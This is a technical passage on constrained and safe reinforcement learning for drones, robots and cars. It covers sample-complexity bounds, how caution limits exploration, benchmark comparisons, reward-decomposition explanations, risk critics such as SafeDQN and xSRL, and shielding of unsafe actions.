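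Requiring a deterministic policy may not reduce return when states and actions are continuous. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on an established result that deterministic policies are sufficient in this setting. To see why this is plausible, suppose the drone measures wind speed precisely. It could take the short route only when the speed falls in a range that occurs on 20% of flights, instead of choosing that route at random 20% of the time. If wind has no effect on the risk, the range is arbitrary. The explanation "it took the short route because the wind was 4.2 metres per second" would then have perfect fidelity but give no good reason for the choice.

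### Limits on each single episode

The drone can ignore what has already happened on the current flight under an average budget, but not under a limit on the cost of every flight.

Suppose a drone's flight has two legs, and a shortcut on either leg adds 3 points and has an even chance of causing one close approach. Under an average budget of one close approach per flight, the drone can take both shortcuts and gain 6 points, although a quarter of its flights will have two close approaches. If instead no flight may have more than one, a drone that doesn't keep count can safely take only one shortcut and gains 3 points. One that does can take the first shortcut, then take the second only if the first caused no close approach, which gains 4.5 points on average and never breaks the limit.

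The action on the second leg now depends on how much of the budget the drone has already used. The explanation that the drone had used up its budget is easy to understand and now accurate. But the state has to include the amount used, and the explanation has to show it, or the drone will seem to act differently in identical situations.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that must hold at every moment of an episode. It proves that a policy without a memory of past cost can be arbitrarily far from the best one, because it must either be too cautious or risk a violation. Tightening a budget on average cost until no episode breaks the limit can also give arbitrarily bad results. The best achievable return can drop sharply after a tiny change in the limit, so a multiplier no longer reliably measures how much return is lost by tightening it. Finding the best policy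 is also NP-hard in this setting.

One practical approach, Sauté, adds the remaining budget to the state the agent observes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares it with other methods. It works poorly for some tasks. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, tested it on a simulated hand that must not drop a pen. It failed 9,100 times during training, compared with 6,667 for constrained policy optimization (CPO). They suspect that the remaining budget is uninformative in such tasks because it doesn't change until the violation happens.

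### How much more data the agent needs

The *sample complexity* of a learning problem is the number of observations an algorithm needs to return a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Vaswani and colleagues worked out this number for CMDPs whose states and actions can all be listed in a table. They assumed that the algorithm can use a simulator to sample the next state for any state and action it chooses, and that the reward and cost at each step lie between 0 and 1.

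The answer depends on whether the finished policy may exceed the budget slightly. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted loss of return. In the *relaxed* version of the problem, the policy may also exceed the budget by up to ε. In the *strict* version, it may not exceed the budget at all. The strict version needs one more quantity, ζ (zeta), the gap between the budget and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Mathematicians call it the Slater constant. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, later found the same pattern for an agent that has no simulator and must learn from whole episodes of H steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the numbers are:

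| Setting | Small violations allowed | No violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (Vaswani and colleagues), in samples | SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ζ² ε²) |
| Whole episodes (Liu and colleagues), in episodes | SAH³ / ε² | SAH⁵ / (ζ² ε²) |

The relaxed bounds match the known data requirement for unconstrained problems. So if small violations are acceptable, adding a constraint requires essentially no extra data, at least in the worst case these bounds describe. The strict bounds are larger, and Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better.

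With a simulator, meeting the strict constraint takes 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as much data as meeting the relaxed one, where ζ is the gap between the cost budget and the cost of the safest policy. If γ is 0.99, the total discounted cost can be as high as 100, so a gap of 10 multiplies the data by about 100 and a gap of 1 multiplies it by about 10,000.

The strict version is harder because the agent can never estimate a policy's cost exactly. To be sure of meeting the budget, the algorithm aims for a slightly tighter one, which lowers return at the exchange rate. Suppose the drone has flown enough to know only that the short route's cost is at most 0.6. It must then limit the short route to one flight in six, and its return falls from 6.8 to about 6.67.

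The exchange rate can be much higher than 8. It is at most the return lost by switching from the best permitted policy to the safest one, divided by ζ. In the two-route example, this limit is (6.8 − 6)/0.1 = 8. Total discounted return is at most 1/(1−γ), so in the worst case the rate is about 1/((1−γ)ζ). To keep the loss of return below ε, the cost estimates must then be accurate to about ε(1−γ)ζ. Because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error, this extra precision accounts for the extra factor. In the relaxed version, the algorithm can loosen the budget a little instead, so a small error in the cost estimate does no harm.

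Researchers have extended these results to other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers agents that run indefinitely and finds that the strict requirement again grows with 1/(ζ²ε²). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a relaxed bound that grows in proportion to the number of constraints. None of these results applies directly to neural networks, which don't treat each state separately. The results suggest that learning to meet a budget close to the lowest achievable cost will take a lot of data, but they can't be used to predict how many flights a real drone would need.

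In these theorems, "no violations" means that the expected cost of the policy the algorithm returns stays within the budget. Training episodes may still exceed it. Liu and colleagues limit total violations during training, but they add up the differences between cost and budget, so a cautious episode can cancel out a dangerous one.

The guarantees also apply to a mixture of policies. Both algorithms solve a series of ordinary problems with different multipliers, and the agent draws one of the resulting policies at random and follows it. For the two-route drone, the multiplier would stay close to 8, and about a fifth of the policies would take the short route. Each policy may be simple to explain, but an explanation of the whole system has to include the random draw. Deploying only the last policy in the series makes the system simpler but loses the proven guarantee.

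### How caution reduces exploration

An agent learns which actions are good by trying them, and a constraint discourages some of the trials. Early penalties for violations can have a lasting effect, because the agent learns to avoid whole areas before it discovers that parts of them are safe and valuable.

A penalty can be strong enough to guarantee safety in theory. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated the size it needs for tasks without randomness in which violations must never happen. They treat an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent loses C points at every step. If a violation follows within H* steps of the point where it becomes unavoidable, the best policy always stays safe as long as

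$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, C has to be above 0.11 if H* is 10, and above 1.73 if H* is 100. Over an endless stay in the trap, these add up to discounted losses of about 11 and 173. A vehicle that needs a long distance to brake therefore needs a much heavier penalty than one that stops quickly.

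This guarantee covers the best policy, which a learning agent may never find. Thomas and colleagues saw some of this difficulty in their method, which uses several models to predict the next state. Their theory had the agent plan for the worst prediction, but averaging over the models worked better in practice, probably because planning for the worst was too conservative and harmed exploration. Training against a worst-case environment has a similar drawback.

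Mani and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Island Navigation, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode with a penalty. They used four versions of the island so that the agent could not memorise a route, and trained agents with and without an extra input that gave the distance to the nearest water. Agents without the extra input came to rate every square as bad. After some early exploration, they moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. They avoided the water but did not reliably reach the goal. Agents given the distance to the water rated only the risky squares as bad, kept exploring and learned the best policy.

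Mani and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by resetting the agent during training so that it would forget its early experiences. The resets led to many more failures and did not improve return much.

A cost budget can have the same effect as a penalty. The researchers trained CPO agents on the pen task with lower and lower cost limits. Dropping the pen counts as a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so a limit of 0.1 allows one drop in ten episodes. Lower limits led to fewer drops but also worse performance, and with a limit of 0.01 the hand learned not to move at all. That behaviour is very easy to explain, but the agent had stopped exploring, and the best policy within that budget may have been much better.

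Shields can also slow learning. Part of the excess caution in all these methods may come from critics that overestimate risk where they have little data. Accounting for the critics' uncertainty can reduce this caution.

### What benchmarks show

Mani and colleagues turned the distance-to-water idea into a general method, SRPL. It trains a second network to predict how many steps remain before the next violation. This network outputs a probability for each range of steps, and the agent receives these probabilities as part of the state. The network learns from the agent's own recent experience, so the method needs no prior data.

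They added SRPL to several existing algorithms and trained each version with five random seeds. This table has the results for CPO:

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in the hand | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Moving to a goal past hazards | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
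| | Cost per 100 training steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons in order | Return | 0.91 | 2.21 |
| | Cost per 100 training steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

Return and safety improved together in all four tasks. The original agents were therefore not on the frontier of what any policy can achieve, and much of their low return came from poor learning. The results varied a lot between seeds. For example, the standard deviation of CPO's return on the pen task was 1,798. Some other algorithms gained less, such as Sauté, whose return on that task rose only from 3,831 to 4,094.

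To measure the frontier, the researchers repeated the training at different levels of strictness on the pen task and on a four-legged walking robot. They varied the cost limit for CPO, and the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier for an algorithm that uses one. They plotted each agent's final return against its total failures during training. Stricter settings led to fewer failures and lower return for every method. With SRPL, CPO had a higher return for the same number of failures, and the advantage was greater at stricter settings. Failures during training matter if the agent learns on a real robot, but they don't measure how safe the finished policy is.

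SRPL can miss distant dangers. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. Once the agent enters the track, it can't avoid that state, but the method rates the entrance as safe because the violation is many steps away. The predicted number of steps to a violation is easier to interpret than most of what a network computes, but they did not test whether it helps people understand the agent.

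The other benchmark is harder because the agent never sees the cost signal. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which learns what is safe from human demonstrations. A person steered a simulated robot with a keyboard to provide 40 demonstrations per task. SafeQIL gives low values to states unlike those in the demonstrations. The researchers trained each method with three seeds and tested it on 40 episodes per task.

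They compared every method with SAC, a standard algorithm with no constraint, by means of a *trade-off ratio*:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{percentage fall in cost, relative to SAC}}{\text{percentage fall in reward, relative to SAC}}$$

A higher ratio means more safety per unit of reward lost. The table also shows the reward of the human demonstrator, whose cost was zero in every task.

| Task | SAC: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | SafeQIL's ratio | Best rival's ratio | Human reward |
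|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 27.47, 49.15 | 5.27, 34.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 11.39 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.81, 392.20 | 27.06, 29.28 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 24.28 |
| Press the right button | 19.49, 299.27 | −3.81, 70.11 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 14.11 |
| Push a box | 1.50, 245.36 | −0.62, 57.20 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 7.46 |

SafeQIL reduced cost in all four tasks, by 30% to 93%, but it had the highest ratio in only one. Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculated a stricter ratio, which adds one standard deviation to each cost and subtracts one standard deviation from each reward. SafeQIL came first in two tasks on that ratio. It did not earn a positive reward in the button and box tasks. *CRAX* defines an agent as safe if its cost per episode is below 25, and SafeQIL's average cost was above that in every task.

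The human results show that the constraint did not cause all of the lost reward. In the first task, the human demonstrator earned 41% of SAC's reward at zero cost, while SafeQIL earned 19% at a cost of 34. In the box task, the demonstrator earned five times SAC's reward without any violations, so SAC was far from the best unconstrained policy and is a poor baseline for measuring how much reward the constraint takes away.

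The ratio of cost reduction to reward loss is misleading for the human demonstrator. Relative to SAC, the demonstrator's cost fell by 100% and reward rose by 397%. Because the rise counts as a negative loss, the ratio is −0.25, lower than any trained agent's, although the demonstrator did better on both measures. The ratio can also favour small reductions in cost. In the box task, one rival method had a ratio of 1.16 after reducing cost by only 27%, while SafeQIL had a ratio of 0.54 after reducing it by 77%.

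Even when the baseline is good, the ratio also cannot identify which mixture of the two routes meets the budget, because every mixture has the same ratio. In the two-route example, always taking the long route lowers cost by 100% and return by 40%, a ratio of 2.5. Taking the short route one time in five lowers them by 80% and 32%, which is also a ratio of 2.5. The ratio is the inverse of the exchange rate, rescaled, and a reader still needs to know the cost and return of each agent.

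When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to 80, 160 and 320, nearly all the methods generally performed worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. More data from a consistent demonstrator might have helped.

### Exploring with a guarantee

Neither benchmark required agents to be safe from the start of training. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) presents a method that is meant to meet this requirement. It learns a model of the environment that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It uses this uncertainty pessimistically when checking the budget, allowing a policy only if the expected cost would be acceptable under every plausible version of the environment. Among the allowed policies, it prefers those with the most uncertain outcomes, because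 it learns the most from them.

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task and explores uncertain situations using only policies it knows to be safe. As the model improves, the worst plausible cost of other policies falls and the agent can add them to the safe set. In the second stage, it looks for the policy with the highest return. An agent that maximized return from the start might never find the best policy, because that policy may lie outside the initial set and the agent would have no reason to explore in its direction. The researchers warn that using filters to correct unsafe actions can also lead to arbitrarily bad exploration.

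They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This guarantee is stronger than that of Liu and colleagues, but individual episodes can still go over the budget by chance. The proof also relies on several assumptions, including that the environment is smooth, meaning similar actions have similar results, and that the designer supplies at least one policy already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or past demonstrations.

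The guarantee limits how good the final policy can be. That policy is close to the best one the agent can reach by expanding from the initial safe set a given number of times. If a better policy lies beyond a region the agent can't prove safe, the agent will never find it. The theoretical data requirement is also high. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, but As and colleagues did not show that so many are necessary.

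In two small control tasks, a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version without pessimism and an earlier exploration method without safety limits both violated the constraints. ActSafe reached a lower return than either, which the researchers attribute to its pessimism.

The researchers also tested a version that uses neural networks to control a robot from camera images. The safety guarantee does not apply to this version because its networks start with random weights, which contain no information about safety. Each agent had 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations did not count, less than 5% of the total training data. After the warm-up, ActSafe had a much lower cost than the other methods in all the standard tasks, with a slightly lower return than the best of them. In three harder tasks, where the agent received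 a reward only at the goal, it earned a far higher return than a version that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the cost budget only once. The cost totals exclude the warm-up, so a company training a real drone would still need a simulator or a closed testing ground for that stage.

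## Explaining choices with separate estimates of reward and risk

Training under a cost budget usually produces two critics, one that estimates future reward and one that estimates future cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the *cost advantage* of an action as its future cost minus the future cost expected under the policy in that state. If a drone's cost advantage for "north" is positive, going north is riskier than what the drone normally does there, which is already a small explanation. Fuller explanations use a method that researchers first developed for agents with no constraint.

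### One value for each part of the reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, study agents whose reward is a sum of named parts. An ordinary agent adds the parts together before it learns, so its critic has a single number for each action. With *reward decomposition*, the agent learns a separate value for each part. Q_c(s,a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so its goal is unchanged:

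$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent preferred action a to action b, the method subtracts the values part by part:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

Suppose a drone chose a detour over the direct route, and its reward has five parts:

| Part of the reward | Detour | Direct route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the package | 80 | 76 | +4 |
| Close approaches to people | −2 | −14 | +12 |
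| Wind damage | −3 | −8 | +5 |
| Flight time | −33 | −20 | −13 |
| Battery use | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| Total | 34 | 28 | +6 |

The detour's total is 6 points better. The differences show that fewer close approaches and less wind damage outweigh the much longer flight, which the totals alone do not reveal.

Five parts are easy to read, but some agents have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has over ten. They therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the parts that settle the choice. The method starts by adding up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which here come to d = 13 + 2 = 15. It then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

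$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

This set can be found by adding advantages from largest to smallest until the sum is large enough. Close approaches contribute 12, which is not enough. Adding wind damage brings the sum to 17, which is enough, so the explanation can leave out the better chance of delivery.

The method also finds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both advantages necessary. Without the smaller advantage, less wind damage, the other is only 12. Flight time alone, at 13, exceeds this, so the method omits battery use as well. The explanation is then that the expected reduction in close approaches and wind damage on the detour outweighs the longer flight.

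If the advantages are all small, the shortened version may need to include every one of them. If the chosen action is better on every part, both sets are empty and the explanation is that the alternative had no advantages. *RAISE* (2026) extends these comparisons to agents trained against worst-case disturbances.

### Values that belong to a different policy

The values explain a choice only if they reflect what the agent will actually do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the values from an earlier method, HRA, do not. HRA trains the value for each part of the reward as if the agent will pursue that part alone from the next step onwards. The gold value is estimated as if the agent will go for the gold, and the treasure value as if it will go for the treasure, although it may not be able to do both.

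They demonstrated the problem in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, where reaching a treasure ends the episode. When the HRA agent was directly below the best treasure, it should have moved up, but it moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until time ran out. Its values showed that it expected to collect both the treasure and the gold after any move except up, which would end the episode with the treasure alone. The gold lay among the cliffs, and the agent's combined policy never went to get it.

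The fix is to work out the best next action for the total reward and use that same action to update every part:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side, and s′ is the next state. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when all the values are stored in a table, this method converges to an optimal policy and to the correct value for each part. So in theory the explanation doesn't reduce the return. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in Cliffworld, which is small enough to calculate the true values, the errors of their network version fell to nearly zero, while HRA's errors stayed large.

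The second test was Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket that has to land on a pad. Its reward includes a crash penalty, a landing bonus, fuel use and several *shaping* rewards, which are extra points that guide learning, such as points for getting closer to the pad. Near the pad, the crash penalty hardly affected the agent's choice to fire the main engine, although one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most there. The minimal sufficient explanation for that choice consisted of shaping rewards for speed and distance. The agent landed safely, so an engineer who wants the crash penalty to influence its choices would not have learned this from its return.

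People can also use these values to work out an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies in which participants did this for several agents, in a driving simulation and in Ms. Pacman. Some participants saw a bar for the value of each part of the reward. The bars helped in both studies, and helped more than a selection of the agent's most important moments did. However, the agents learned with HRA, so the bars may not have matched the reward the agents could actually expect. Participants could still infer the right priorities, perhaps because a part with a large weight tends to have a large bar even when its value is overestimated.

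### SafeDQN: learning risk and utility separately from the start

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, apply the idea to driving under a safety constraint. Their agent, SafeDQN, learns separate estimates of future reward, called utility, and future crashes, called risk. It chooses the action with the best balance of the two, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. A person can understand its actions, such as changing lanes or setting a target speed.

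They tested it in six simulated traffic scenarios, with four training runs each. The table compares it with PPO, a standard algorithm with a fixed crash penalty, and RCPO+, a constrained algorithm that also has separate critics for reward and safety. Each cell gives the return and the percentage of episodes that ended in a crash.

| Scenario | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 141, 8% | 149, 4% | 150, 0% |
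| Right turn | 111, 10% | 71, 4% | 156, 0% |
| Roundabout | 118, 18% | 66, 6% | 44, 0% |
| Highway driving | 144, 20% | 153, 16% | 107, 18% |
| Highway merge | 45, 2% | 21, 0% | 5, 0% |
| Highway split | 148, 6% | 66, 0% | 132, 0% |

SafeDQN had no crashes in five of the six scenarios, and on the two turns it also had the highest return. At the roundabout it earned about a third of PPO's return, and on the merge almost nothing. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that their set of actions doesn't suit deterministic policies on highways. The results are somewhat optimistic for all the algorithms, because the researchers discarded all but the safest policies from each training run and then took the highest return among those left. The last policy in a run might do worse.

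Because risk was estimated separately from reward, the researchers could test how well the risk estimate predicted crashes, which is impossible when one number combines safety and performance. They flagged an action as high-risk if its estimated risk passed a threshold, then checked whether a crash followed immediately. *Recall* is the share of crashes that followed a flagged action, and *precision* is the share of flagged actions that led to a crash.

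| Scenario | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway merge | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Highway driving | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Highway split | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In highway driving, about four in five warnings were for actions that did not lead to an immediate crash. An explanation that the car slowed down because of high risk would usually have greatly overstated the risk in that scenario. SafeDQN also crashed only in highway driving, so a poor risk estimate may have contributed to both problems.

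The test leaves out risks further ahead, where SafeDQN's estimates have the same weakness as HRA's. SafeDQN calculates the risk of an action by assuming that the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but the car's later choices also take speed into account. Entering a roundabout could therefore look safe because a very careful driver would stop in time, even if this car wouldn't. The researchers also tried using the same next action for both estimates, as Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend. At the roundabout, this raised the return from 44 to 97, and neither version crashed. In highway driving, however, it raised the crash rate from 18% to 38%. The researchers kept the simpler version as their main method despite the weakness in its risk estimates.

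Utility and risk are not fully separate either. The reward includes a penalty of 100 points for a crash, so a low utility estimate can also indicate danger. A person who reads "low utility, low risk" can't tell whether the agent expects a slow journey or a crash that the risk estimate missed.

Schmidt and colleagues also calculated how much each nearby car contributed to the risk estimate. Many of their agents gave the most weight to cars that were close and might cross their path, which is sensible. But the reward and risk estimates were both sensitive to small changes in the input, and the researchers did not test the explanations on people.

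### xSRL: adding risk to a finished policy

SafeDQN has to learn its estimates during training, but Shefin and colleagues designed xSRL for agents that are already trained. xSRL leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent loses no return, and fits two new critics to it, one for the task reward and one for risk. Both critics learn from records of the agent's own behaviour and estimate what will happen if it keeps following its policy, which avoids SafeDQN's optimism about future driving. In the environments Shefin and colleagues used, an episode ends at the first violation, so the risk value is roughly the chance of a violation, with distant violations counting for less. Training the critics takes extra data and computation.

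xSRL puts these numbers on a graph produced by an earlier method, which McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, designed to summarise a whole policy. CAPS works in four steps:

1. It records up to 500 time steps of the agent's behaviour.
2. It groups similar states with a decision tree. A taller tree gives more groups, and the method picks the height that best balances accuracy against the size of the graph.
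3. It draws an arrow between groups for each action that takes the agent from one to the other, with the probability of that move.
4. It labels each group in words, from phrases that the user supplies, such as "on the left slope" and "moving right slowly".

McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs with 120 online workers, using Mountain Car, in which a car has to roll back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Participants saw one frame and had to find the matching group in the graph and predict the car's next action. With CAPS, 70% of answers got both right, compared with 16% for the best rival graph. The paper's headline figures of 80% and 10% come from the 20 longest responses for each method. The rival graphs had no verbal labels, which may account for much of the gap.

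xSRL attaches the average task and risk values to each group of states. If the agent has a separate safety policy that takes over in dangerous states, xSRL also labels each arrow as a task decision or a safety decision, depending on which policy chose most of the actions in that group. The label therefore records which component was in control. An agent with a single policy has no such labels, even if it learned that policy under a cost budget.

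#### Fidelity

The error in the graph's risk values was 33.2% for the agent with a safety policy called AdvExRL and between 43.1% and 62.8% for the other four agents tested. The paper's introduction gives an error of less than 33.5%, which is true only of the AdvExRL agent. The highest error was for SQRL, which optimises reward and safety together in one policy. Shefin and colleagues suspect that joint training makes risk harder to isolate, but each method learned about danger in its own way, so other differences could explain the result. Errors in the task values were lower, between 25.6% and 39.2%.

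They could test the labels on two agents. The graph identified the policy in control 59.2% of the time for AdvExRL and 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF, an agent with a different safety policy. With only two possible answers, 59.2% is not much better than guessing. The higher score is also less impressive than it looks, because the task policy made most of RRL-MF's decisions and a graph that always answered "task" would also have scored well.

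#### The user study

The user study had 270 participants, a mix of university students and people recruited online, with 30 in each of nine conditions. Each condition paired one of three safety methods (AdvExRL, RRL-MF or SQRL) with one of three explanations (the task and risk values alone, a CAPS graph or an xSRL graph).

The agent had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles. Participants watched it succeed normally, fail when the researchers interfered with its actions, and succeed despite the interference when it had a safety method. They answered three questions about the agent with and without the safety method: what it would do in a risky state, why it chose an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Finally, they picked the safer of the two agents. The last column of the table averages the results for the three safety methods.

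| Explanation | Correct, no safety method | Correct, with safety method | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values alone | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The graph mattered more than the safety information. xSRL and CAPS had the same score for agents without a safety method, and people with the plain CAPS graph picked the safer agent slightly more often than people with xSRL. For agents with a safety method, xSRL's 3.7-point lead is about 10 extra correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance.

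xSRL's lead over CAPS also came from one agent, RRL-MF. For AdvExRL and SQRL, the two graphs scored within about one point of each other. For RRL-MF, the paper reports 78.9% for xSRL and 40.2% for CAPS, but 40.2% is inconsistent with CAPS's overall average of 73.7%, which implies a score of about 68%. The real gap was therefore probably around 11 points. Because the scores combine all three questions, they could hide a benefit on the question about why the agent acted, where task and safety labels should help most.

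Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show how much any explanation method helped. Participants had already seen videos of the agent failing without a safety method and succeeding with one, so some may have picked the safer agent from memory.

Shefin and colleagues found a clearer use for the safety information in debugging. The risk values showed which groups of states were most dangerous. The researchers interfered with the agent's actions in those states to confirm that it was vulnerable, then used the same risk critic to determine when a safety policy should take over. This made the agent much safer without retraining its original policy. A plain CAPS graph has no risk values, so a developer couldn't use it this way. For an engineer, this may be a better reason to use xSRL than the user study's results.

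### Does the explanation come from the constraint?

Most of the information these methods provide comes from estimating cost separately from reward, which doesn't require a constraint. Suppose the drone in the five-part example had a cost budget for close approaches instead of a penalty. Its cost critic estimates 0.25 close approaches on the detour and 1.75 on the direct route, and its multiplier is 8, so the weighted costs are 2 and 14 points, as in the table. An unconstrained drone with a fixed penalty of 8 points per close approach would have the same values and the same minimal sufficient explanation.

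The experiments also suggest that separate estimates of reward and risk don't require a safety-constrained agent. The crash penalty in Lunar Lander and the penalty for dying in Ms. Pacman were ordinary parts of the reward, and Shefin and colleagues fitted a risk critic to an agent that had no safety method. Even a designer who merged everything into one reward can separate it later. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the reward function's code, identifies the meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return each of them separately.

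A risk estimate explains an agent's choice only if risk influenced that choice. A risk critic fitted to an unconstrained policy predicts the risk of following that policy, but it played no part in the agent's choices. "It turned to avoid people" is true only if close approaches to them influenced training, whether through a budget, a penalty or a separate safety policy.

Separate estimates of reward and risk may not explain an agent's choice. SafeDQN chooses actions by comparing its estimates directly, so they are the actual basis of the choice, even if they are inaccurate. Many other constrained agents have a separate policy network trained using reward and risk critics, and it may choose an action with worse estimates than another. An engineer should measure how often this happens before showing anyone the estimates, since they can't justify such a choice.

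With a budget, the designer can justify the weight on cost by explaining that 8 is the weight at which the drone stays within one close approach per ten flights.

With a budget, comparing advantages and disadvantages can also fail to explain a choice. In the two-route example, the short route has an advantage of 4 points in return and a disadvantage of 4 in weighted cost, so the routes have equal totals. No set of advantages outweighs the disadvantages, so neither route has a minimal sufficient explanation.

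## Explaining a shield that blocks unsafe actions

A shield rules out an action because the action's calculated risk is above a fixed threshold, which is a simpler reason than a comparison of advantages. But the shield is usually a large lookup table that doesn't show where the risk comes from.

### How to compute a shield

The designer supplies a model of the environment, a safety rule and a threshold. The model is a Markov decision process with a known probability for each possible next state, and the rule might be that the drone must never hit a building. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as the delivery address, so it is often much smaller than the problem the agent has to solve.

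The *risk* of a state is the probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_{\pi} \Pr_{\pi}\big(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps of } s\big)$$

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',\,h-1)$$

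The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than the threshold, ε.

Suppose a drone is in the cell directly west of a building, and another building stands directly north of the first. At each step, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone northeast instead of where it meant to go. If the drone flies east, it crashes whatever the wind does, so the risk is 1. If it flies north, it crashes only if the wind pushes it into the other building, so the risk is 0.05. The cell's risk is the lower of the two, 0.05.

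If the drone is one cell further west, flying east takes it into the risky cell 95% of the time, so the risk of that action is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Flying north has no risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows both actions, while a shield with a threshold of 0.03 blocks east. In the cell next to the building, the stricter shield allows no action and needs a fallback, such as the least risky action or an emergency landing.

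The risk of a whole flight can exceed the threshold, because the calculation assumes that the drone will behave as safely as possible after the current step, while the agent is free to take another risk on the next one. A drone that takes a 3% risk on each of 20 steps crashes on 46% of flights, even though a shield with a threshold of 0.03 approves every step. It would therefore be wrong to tell the public that this shield keeps the chance of a crash below 3%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a designer could also count the risks already taken, but that such shields are harder to compute and tend to be too conservative.

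A threshold of zero does not have this problem. The designer can also replace the probabilities with an imaginary opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome. The algorithm marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks any state from which the opponent can force the drone into a marked one. A drone that stays out of the marked states never breaks the rule, as long as the model is right.

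### Blocking before the choice or overriding it afterwards

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept one. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the allowed action with the highest estimated return. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning if the agent associates its own choice with the results of the replacement.

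Pre-shields and post-shields need different explanations. With a pre-shield, the agent chose the action, so an explanation has to cover which actions the shield ruled out and why the agent preferred one of the rest. With a post-shield, the shield may have replaced the agent's choice. In that case, the explanation has to come from the replacement rule, because one based on the agent's estimates would justify an action that the agent never took.

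*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the designs on a simulated drone that has to hover at a fixed point, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones, moving them to the nearest safe action, and blocking them in advance all prevented every violation. Random replacement had the highest average reward, perhaps because it made the agent try a wide range of safe actions. Moving to the nearest safe action makes the agent try the edge of the safe range far more often than the middle. Blocking was at a disadvantage in tasks with continuous actions because the method used could only represent the safe actions as a box centred on the full range, which may exclude many of them.

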